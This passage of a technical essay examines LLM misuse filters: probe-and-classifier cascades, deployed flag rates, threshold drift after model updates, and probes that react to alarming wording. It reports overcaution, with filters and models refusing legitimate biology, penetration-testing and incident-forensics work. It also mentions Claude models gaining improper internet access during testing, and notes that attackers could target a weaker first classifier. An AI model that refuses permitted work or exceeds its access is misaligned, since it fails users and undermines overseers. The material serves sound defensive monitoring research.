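Nearly all of the compute goes to benign prompts because harmful ones are so rare. The running-average probe cut compute more than tenfold without significantly lowering the log-scaled AUROC. At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happened because the two made different errors, so the probe removed many more false alarms than correct detections. They warn that people trying to get past the filter might find the weaker first classifier easier to fool, which a fixed test set wouldn't reveal.

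They also suggested including the first classifier's score in the final decision, and Anthropic's next system did so.

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two separate language models. The smaller model checked every exchange, using about a third as much compute as the larger one, and escalated about 10% of exchanges to the larger model. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, 77% of it on the first check. Replacing the smaller model with a linear probe removes almost all of the first check's compute.

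The probe reads activations from every layer of the monitored model and calculates a linear score at each token. In training, it averages the scores over the last 16 tokens, so one odd token has little effect. For example, if fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 10, the average is still about −3.1. Shorter and longer windows both gave worse results. In use, the system uses a running average instead of the window, so it stores one number rather than 16.

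The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which causes a problem. Many harmful exchanges begin with harmless text, and an ordinary loss would push the probe to raise its score on those openings too. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by how high its smoothed score *s* is:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × errorₜ, where *w*ₜ = e^(*s*ₜ) / Σ e^(*s*)

Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. In a benign exchange, the same weights put most of the penalty on the highest scores. For example, if a benign exchange has 99 smoothed scores of −4 and one of 3, the unweighted average error is about 0.05, but the weighted loss is about 2.8 because the one high score gets 92% of the weight. This weighting suits a filter that checks text as the model writes it, since a single high score is enough to stop the response. Leaving out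 either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe miss more attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers by setting each one's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, then testing it on about 7,000 attempts by human testers to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe did better than the smaller language model and almost as well as the larger one, which they fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. With the best settings, about 1.4% of attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe didn't flag. The total may include attempts that the model itself refused, so this figure may not be the probe's miss rate.

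The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the fine-tuned models did. All the thresholds were set on general conversations, so the classifiers flagged the same share of those conversations but different shares of scientists' questions. The probe nearly matched the larger model in this comparison, but for a biology service it could perform clearly worse once both ran at the same FPR on biology questions.

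A weighted average of the probe and the larger model caught more than either alone, and more than an average of the two language models. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well, so most of the gain is probably real. They explain the gain by showing that the probe's scores correlate less with the larger model's than the smaller model's do. However, they measured these correlations on attempted attacks, while the cascade's false alarms depend on the correlation among benign exchanges, which could be different.

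In the final system, the probe checks everything and escalates exchanges above a threshold to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then combines their log-odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Unlike in a simple cascade, the second classifier can't clear an exchange by itself. If the probe's log-odds are 4 and the classifier's are −1, the final score is 1.75, which could still be above the final threshold. The probe's accuracy among its highest scores therefore matters here, so a probe used this way needs a good partial AUC in both ranges. Kramár and colleagues likewise got their best accuracy at low compute by pairing probes with a prompted language model.

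### What the deployed rates show

Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A shadow deployment scores live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, these rates would produce about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 flags a day.

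These figures show why multiplying the rates is unreliable. If the final score alone would flag 0.1% of traffic, as in the tests on WildChat, multiplying by 5.5% would predict a flag rate of 0.0055%, a ninth of the actual rate. The comparison is rough because the live threshold may have been different. Some of the correlation also arises because the final score includes the probe's score.

| System | Relative computation | Serious failures found | Live traffic flagged |
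|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger model and uses almost no computation on the first check, so it needs about an eighth as much computation as the previous cascade. But even a small probe can slow a service down. When Alfano and colleagues ran their recurrent probe on one of the graphics processors that ran the language model, total output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

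The accuracy comparison is less certain. A serious failure means that a tester got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. One failure in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the observed rates of all the other systems. The flag rate is higher than those of the two middle systems but far below the 0.38% reported for an earlier published version. Anthropic measured the rates at different times and with different Claude models, so differences in traffic may explain some of the variation.

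The system's FPR is lower than its flag rate of 0.05% if some of the flagged exchanges are harmful. The difference hardly matters when harmful exchanges are much rarer than flagged ones. But if one exchange in 2,500 were harmful and the system caught 80% of the harmful exchanges, the FPR would be about 0.018%.

A provider can estimate the difference between the flag rate and the FPR by reading a random sample of flagged exchanges. If 190 of 200 are benign, the FPR is about 95% of the flag rate, or 0.0475% here. The provider should calculate the FPR separately for groups such as scientists, who may get far more false alarms than average. A shadow deployment also can't show how people respond to refusals. Some would rephrase a refused question and try again, which could add flags.

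### Which classifier gives the reason for a block?

The final score in Anthropic's cascade is a linear score with two inputs, one from a probe and one from a language model, so an auditor with both values could check the sum. A developer could also see which input contributed more to a false alarm. But both classifiers are opaque, so a user would learn only that the combined score was high, without a reason they could dispute.

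Replacing the probe with a score on named features would not fully solve this. At the rates in the shadow deployment, the system escalates 110 exchanges for every one it flags. A reason for escalation, such as "asks for working attack code", might apply equally to the other 109, so it can't explain why the system blocked this one. The explanation has to come from the second check, which separated the blocked exchange from the ones that passed.

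A transparent first classifier still gives the user grounds for appeal. Suppose the earlier points rule escalates every request with at least 3 points. The consultant's request to test a client's web server scores exactly 3 and goes to an opaque classifier, which blocks it. If the consultant can show that they own the server, the request loses the two points for naming someone else's system and its total drops to 1. It should not have reached the second classifier, so the provider should lift the block regardless of that classifier's score.

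The first classifier also fully explains why most exchanges pass. An auditor could confirm that the system never blocks a request that lacks certain named features, which would be a useful promise to honest users. This works only if the provider always lets exchanges below the escalation threshold pass.

### An inspectable score as the first check

The main obstacle to using named features in the first check is the computation needed to extract them. If a language model has to answer questions about every exchange, the first check may take as much computation as the second. The features have to be ones that ordinary software can find, or that the monitored model can provide with little extra computation.

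Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first check of this kind, although the check was for improper actions by Claude models during testing rather than misuse by customers. It searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and selected 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. Anyone can understand why the search selected a record and what kind of record it would leave out.

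The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is weak evidence about the miss rate, because a search that caught only 40% of such incidents would still have a small chance of finding all four. The four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually similar. An earlier search, which used an AI agent to find records where Claude might have had internet access, missed a set of them, including one with an incident. An error like this in the first selection can hide cases from every later check.

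Features from inside the model are another option. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with short rules that combine a few sparse autoencoder features using "and", "or" and "not". A rule might flag text if either of two features is present and a third is absent. Over 24 classification tasks, the rules used 3.8 features on average and were right 80.5% of the time, against 81.7% for probes with about 16,000 features. The comparison favored the rules because they could use every layer and token, while the probes read only one layer at the last token. With the same restricted access, one version of the rules trailed the probes by 7.6 points.

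These rules seem better suited to escalating requests than to blocking them. The method first ranks features by the difference between how often they appear in positive and negative examples, which for a single feature is TPR minus FPR. A feature with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20% therefore ranks above one with a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 0.1%, although only the second has an FPR low enough for blocking. The resulting rule has no threshold to adjust, so its FPR is fixed. It would be usable as a first check if that FPR were a few per cent, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is.

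### An inspectable score as the final check

Computing the named features only in a second check makes the processing load manageable. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds of processing per request, so checking 10 million exchanges a day would keep about 710 graphics processors busy. Checking only 5.5% of them would need about 39, though users with escalated requests would still have to wait.

This arrangement also gives every blocked user a complete reason, since the named-feature score makes the decision. But it leaves some unequal treatment unexplained, because two requests with the same features can have different outcomes if the opaque probe escalates only one of them. An auditor could look for unfairness by comparing how often the probe escalates benign requests from different groups of users.

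The final score can also have a higher FPR than the filter as a whole, because it runs only on exchanges the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 5% of benign exchanges, the named-feature score can flag 2% of those and still keep the overall FPR at 0.1%. But the benign exchanges that get escalated are the ones that look most harmful, and the features may not separate them well from real misuse. Two honest security requests and a real attack could easily share the same answers to four questions. Before using the score to make the decision, a provider should therefore measure its partial AUC up to a 2% FPR on escalated exchanges only.

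### An inspectable score as a separate check

An inspectable score can also run beside an opaque filter without blocking anything, and send cases where the two disagree to a reviewer. If the filter blocks a request that has none of the score's suspicious features, either the block was a mistake or the list of features is incomplete. If the filter passes a request with a high score, it may have missed misuse.

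Missed cases are very hard to find by random sampling. Suppose 100 of 10 million daily exchanges are harmful and the first classifier fails to escalate 10 of them. Reviewers would have to read about 2.5 million unescalated exchanges to have a 95% chance of seeing one. They could find missed cases far more efficiently by reading the few hundred unescalated exchanges with the highest inspectable scores, as long as that score makes different errors from the first classifier. Shone and Dunlap's detectors, which use individual neurons, might help because they need no labelled examples and so wouldn't reproduce mistakes in the classifier's training labels.

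A separate check can tolerate a higher FPR than blocking or deciding escalated cases, because its false positives take up reviewers' time but don't lead to refusals. However, it doesn't give blocked users a reason. A provider could start with a separate check, use the disagreements to improve the features, and move the score into the final check only if it catches enough misuse on escalated exchanges at the required FPR.

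## Checking the filter on new inputs, new model versions and legitimate users

A filter that meets its false-positive limit at launch may exceed it a few months later. The company may have updated the model, users may be asking about different things, or the original test may have left out the users who get the most false alarms. Partial AUC can miss all three problems, and a model update is the easiest to overlook.

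### How a threshold can fail while the ranking holds

Adding the same positive number to every score doesn't change their order, so the AUC and the partial AUC stay the same. But if the provider keeps the old threshold, some benign exchanges that used to score just below it are now above it. For example, signal A from earlier has an FPR of 1% at a threshold of 2.33. If a model update adds 0.5 to every score, the FPR rises to 3.4%. With 10 million exchanges a day, that adds about 240,000 false flags.

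| Change to every score | AUC | FPR at the old threshold | TPR at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.921 | 0.24% | 20% |
| None | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% |
| +0.5 | 0.921 | 3.4% | 57% |

The same upward shift increases the FPR by a larger factor when the limit is stricter. Adding 0.5 multiplies the FPR by 2.5 if the provider had set the threshold for 5%, by 3.4 for 1% and by 4.8 for 0.1%. A downward shift is harder to notice because users see fewer false alarms and have no reason to complain. In the first row, the filter catches only about half as much misuse as it did before the shift.

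### Frozen thresholds after 16 model updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how much real model updates change the FPR. They trained linear probes on open-weight language models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the next version of the model, keeping the old probe and threshold. The study makes 18 comparisons across 16 public updates, because it tests two of the updates on two sets of prompts.

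The first nine comparisons mostly involved turning a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. The FPR at least doubled in eight of them, though in three of those eight it rose to only 2.1 to 2.4 times its original value. The other nine comparisons mostly involved updates to models that already followed instructions. The FPR at least doubled in two of these and fell by about 95% in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons.

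| Update | FPR after, relative to before | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both chat | 1.2 | 73%, 74% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

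(The first ratio is an average over many random splits of the benign prompts, so it isn't exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

Whenever the FPR doubled, the TPR also rose, so those filters missed less misuse but would have blocked many more legitimate users. The last update in the table had the opposite effect and halved the TPR.

The second group of nine is probably the most relevant to a company that updates a finished chatbot. Both large rises in that group came with a change in prompt formatting, such as new default instructions placed before the user's message. In the six updates that kept the same format, the FPR changed by a factor of two or more only once, when it fell. Six updates are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that large rises may be less common than the first group implies. The results also suggest that a new prompt format is worth checking even if the model stays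 the same.

The content of the new training data seems to matter more than the amount. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model for 25 steps on a safety dataset, and the FPR at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target at most. Each figure comes from a single training run. Safety training did the most damage to the threshold here, although a company might reasonably assume that it can only help the filter. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference, since the FPR still at least doubled in seven of the first nine comparisons.

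A check based on AUC would have missed nearly all of this. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counts a probe as out of date if its AUC falls below 0.70 or drops by at least 0.05. None of the 18 comparisons meets either criterion. In Duan's own experiments, quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run, caused such a drop in only about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54%. These results help in deciding when to retrain a probe, but they don't show that a threshold still works after quantisation, because Duan didn't measure the FPR at a fixed threshold.

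Duan's results also show why the full AUC is a poor way to detect worse ranking at low FPRs. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall in AUC across all updates was 0.024, but the median fall in the TPR at an FPR of 1% was 10 percentage points. The TPR figure is rough because each test had only about 150 benign prompts.

### Checking and re-setting the threshold without new labels

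The provider already has the benign prompts that it used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim's check runs them through the old and new versions of the model and compares the mean and standard deviation of the scores. With *T* as the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ as the old mean and standard deviation, and μ₁ and σ₁ as the new ones, the estimated change in the FPR is:

FPR ratio = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀) / σ₀)]

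The check raises an alarm if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For signal A, a rise of 0.5 in the mean gives a ratio of 3.4. If the standard deviation also grows from 1 to 1.2, the ratio is 6.4, so comparing only the means would badly underestimate it.

Shire and Kim tried the check on 156 comparisons, which they got by repeating the first group at different layers of the models. It caught 92% of the cases where the FPR had doubled or halved and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria caught 2%. Counting how many stored prompts the filter now flags worked about as well as the formula, catching 94% and correctly passing 89%.

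Counting is easier to explain and doesn't assume that scores follow a normal curve, so it seems the better choice when the provider has enough benign prompts. At a limit of 0.1%, it needs many more of them. The formula works with fewer prompts but, like other methods that assume normal scores, is less reliable at such low rates.

If the FPR has moved, the provider can use the same prompts to choose a new threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, but the TPR didn't always recover. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in FPR, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the threshold was reset. A provider would notice this loss only if it also kept some labelled harmful prompts and scored them again.

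The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic the threshold is meant for. They also need protection from tampering, because harmful prompts added to them could push the new threshold too high.

Resetting the threshold using live traffic is riskier, because the amount of misuse in it can change. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps flagging the same share of traffic after an update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update, the method raised the threshold, and the TPR fell to between 21% and 23% on one of the two data sets. This problem is smaller if misuse stays far below the flag rate.

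Another repair translates the new model's activations back into the old model's, so that the old probe still works on them. Duan found that this restored the AUC in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried two versions, one left the FPR off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, and the other did so in about half. The provider therefore has to measure the FPR again after any repair.

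A score on named features can drift when the language model that answers its questions changes, even though the score doesn't read the chatbot's activations. Suppose a new version of that model wrongly says yes more often to "names a system the user does not own". In the earlier points rule, each wrong yes adds 2 points, so a request for working attack code to test the user's own server would go from 3 points to 5, and the rule would flag it. Raising the threshold to the next usable value, 7, would let through most of the misuse that the rule is meant to catch. It's better to use the log to find the question whose answers changed, and fix that question.

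### Mistaking alarming words for harm

A score can fail on new inputs even if the model never changes, as happened when a Gemini probe missed attacks in very long prompts. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes detect harm or only the phrasing that usually comes with it.

Each probe was trained on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, and was more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same two collections. Naive Bayes, a simple model that uses only words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

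Naive Bayes is itself a linear score. Each word's weight is the logarithm of how much more often it appears in harmful training requests than in harmless ones. Its success is more likely due to an easy test than to any advantage of scores that people can inspect. When Wang and colleagues tried the probes on two other collections of harmful requests, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests.

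In the next test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same phrasing, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o expressed the same harmless content in different sentence patterns, they flagged between 0% and 17%. Much of what the probes had learned was therefore the style of the collections of harmful requests.

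The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts from XSTest, which are harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

These results raise serious concerns about training data, but they don't rule out better performance from linear scores. The researchers trained the probes on at most 500 requests per collection, apparently without hard negatives, and didn't set a threshold for a low FPR. A probe that Shire and Kim trained on 4,000 prompts from a single safety dataset, with its threshold set for a 1% FPR, flagged only about 5% of XSTest's safe prompts before the model update. Some of that improvement comes from the stricter threshold, which also lets more misuse through. Nonlinear classifiers did about as badly as linear ones on the rewritten requests, so linearity isn't the main cause of the poor results.

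A high accuracy or partial AUC on standard data is weak evidence unless the harmful and benign examples have similar topics, wording and style. A team can test this by writing a harmless twin for each harmful request and reporting the false-positive rate on the twins. If the score is based on words, the team can also read its weights and see whether "how to" or "kill" counts for too much. A score based on yes-or-no questions needs the twin test as much as a probe does, because the language model answering the questions may also react to alarming words.

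### Error rates for particular groups

The overall FPR is an average over benign traffic:

overall FPR = Σ (group's share of benign exchanges × group's FPR)

Small groups hardly affect it, however often the filter blocks them. In this invented example, the service has 10 million benign exchanges a day:

| Group | Benign exchanges a day | FPR | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
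| Biologists | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Speakers of one dialect | 200,000 | 0.2% | 400 |
| Everyone else | 9,690,000 | 0.016% | 1,550 |
| All users | 10,000,000 | 0.05% | 4,950 |

The filter meets an overall false-positive rate (FPR) limit of 0.05%. But a biologist who sends 50 requests a day gets five false refusals a day, while most other people who send that many get about one every four months. Halving the FPR for biologists would lower the overall rate by only 0.005 percentage points, so a team that tracks only the overall rate has little reason to fix the problem.

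Security staff and biologists get more false alarms because their ordinary work resembles misuse. Speakers of a dialect may get higher scores than other users for the same request if the score reacts to phrasing and the benign training data contains little of their dialect's ordinary phrasing. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with English text and didn't compare dialects, so their study can't show how large this effect is. To measure it without guessing users' dialects from their private messages, a provider could ask speakers to write the same harmless requests in the dialect and in the standard language, then compare the flag rates.

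For professional groups, the provider can sample requests from users who have verified their occupation, or ask practitioners to write typical ones. Each group needs its own sample of benign requests. A small group's false-positive rate will often be uncertain, so the report should include the counts behind each rate.

The FPR on hard negatives should also be measured separately, because averaging them with ordinary traffic hides changes. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR of Shire and Kim's probe was only 1.2 times its old value on general benign prompts, but 2.2 times on XSTest's safe prompts. In the Mistral model with the largest rise, the probe at one layer flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few to confirm an FPR of 0.1%, but enough to detect changes this large.

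### Legitimate work that filters blocked in 2026

Deployed filters treat groups of users very differently, partly by design. The August update that cut Fable 5's biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% mainly helped people with medical and educational questions. According to Anthropic, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The average false-alarm rate probably fell a lot, but the gap between biologists and everyone else may have grown.

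In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1's filter also intervened less often than Fable 5's, but according to Anthropic it still redirected penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, and scans of compiled programs for vulnerabilities. According to the model's system card, its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin to account for Fable 5.1's greater cyber capabilities.

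Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same approach in November. Fable 5.2 keeps strong safeguards in both fields, and organisations doing legitimate security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. This in effect gives verified professionals a different filter, which is a sensible way to lower their false-positive rate without loosening the filter for everyone, but it helps only those granted access. When Fable 5.1 launched, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

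Filters have also affected AI researchers. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against developing advanced language models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised, decided to make the safeguards visible and warned that users might get more false positives while it refined them. People can't report an intervention they don't know about, so a low number of complaints would have been weak evidence that the safeguards rarely affected legitimate users.

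Blocks can be most harmful in an emergency. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July. Its usual cloud-based model refused to help with the forensic analysis, and switching to an open-weight model delayed the response. Bianco works for a security company and argues for fewer restrictions on defenders. The refusal may also have come from the model's training rather than from a filter. Bianco advises security teams to track how often models refuse them, which would also help a provider find false alarms that its own tests miss.

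These accounts show that filters block legitimate work, but none gives the share of professionals' requests affected. An 85% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 3% or from 1% to 0.15%, and perhaps only 0.15% would be tolerable for someone who uses the model all day. Readers could calculate the share if providers published how many benign requests they tested for each group and how many the filter flagged.

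### A routine for re-checking the filter

The provider should re-check the filter after any of these events, and on a regular schedule in case it misses one:

| Trigger | What to recompute first |
|---|---|
| New, fine-tuned or quantised model | FPR on stored benign prompts and TPR on stored harmful ones |
| New prompt format or default instructions | The same two rates, with the prompts in the new format |
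| New version of the model that answers a score's questions | Share of "yes" answers to each question, then both rates |
| Retrained filter or changed policy | Both rates, plus the FPR on hard negatives and for each group |
| New product, country or type of user | FPR on a fresh benign sample from the new traffic |
| Sudden change in flags or appeals | Share of benign exchanges in a random sample of flagged ones |

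A retrained filter should be checked again because an improvement in one area can cause false alarms in another. The classifier that Anthropic added in June blocked a reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more routine coding.

It's best to do the check before the new version handles real traffic. If either rate has moved, the provider should reset the threshold and then confirm it on benign prompts not used to choose it. If the partial AUC has fallen too, a new threshold won't be enough, and the provider needs to refit the score.

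Each check should also compare the new rates with those at the original launch. If three updates each raise the FPR by 40%, none of them doubles the previous rate, but together they raise it to 2.7 times the launch rate. A test that flags only a doubling from one version to the next would miss this.

The record of each check should include the versions of the model, prompt format, score and benign test set, the old and new thresholds, and the dates when each was in force. An auditor can then tell which rule applied to a disputed decision. The record should also give the number of prompts and flags for every group, because nobody can work out the uncertainty from a percentage alone.

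The provider should also decide in advance when to withdraw a threshold. Suppose the FPR limit is 0.1% and the new version is tested on 10,000 benign prompts. If the filter flags 25, the 95% interval for the FPR is about 0.16% to 0.37%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the provider should stop using the threshold to refuse requests. If the filter flags 15, the interval is about 0.08% to 0.25%, and the provider needs to score more prompts before deciding. Setting a maximum FPR for each important group and a minimum TPR also makes sense, because an update could halve detection without raising the overall FPR.

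After a provider withdraws a threshold, the safest course is to keep running the old model with its old threshold until a new threshold passes the check. If the new model is already live and there are too many false alarms, the provider can send flagged exchanges to a second classifier or a reviewer in the meantime. That doesn't help if detection has fallen, because the filter never flags the missed exchanges. In that case, the provider should go back to the old model or temporarily lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.
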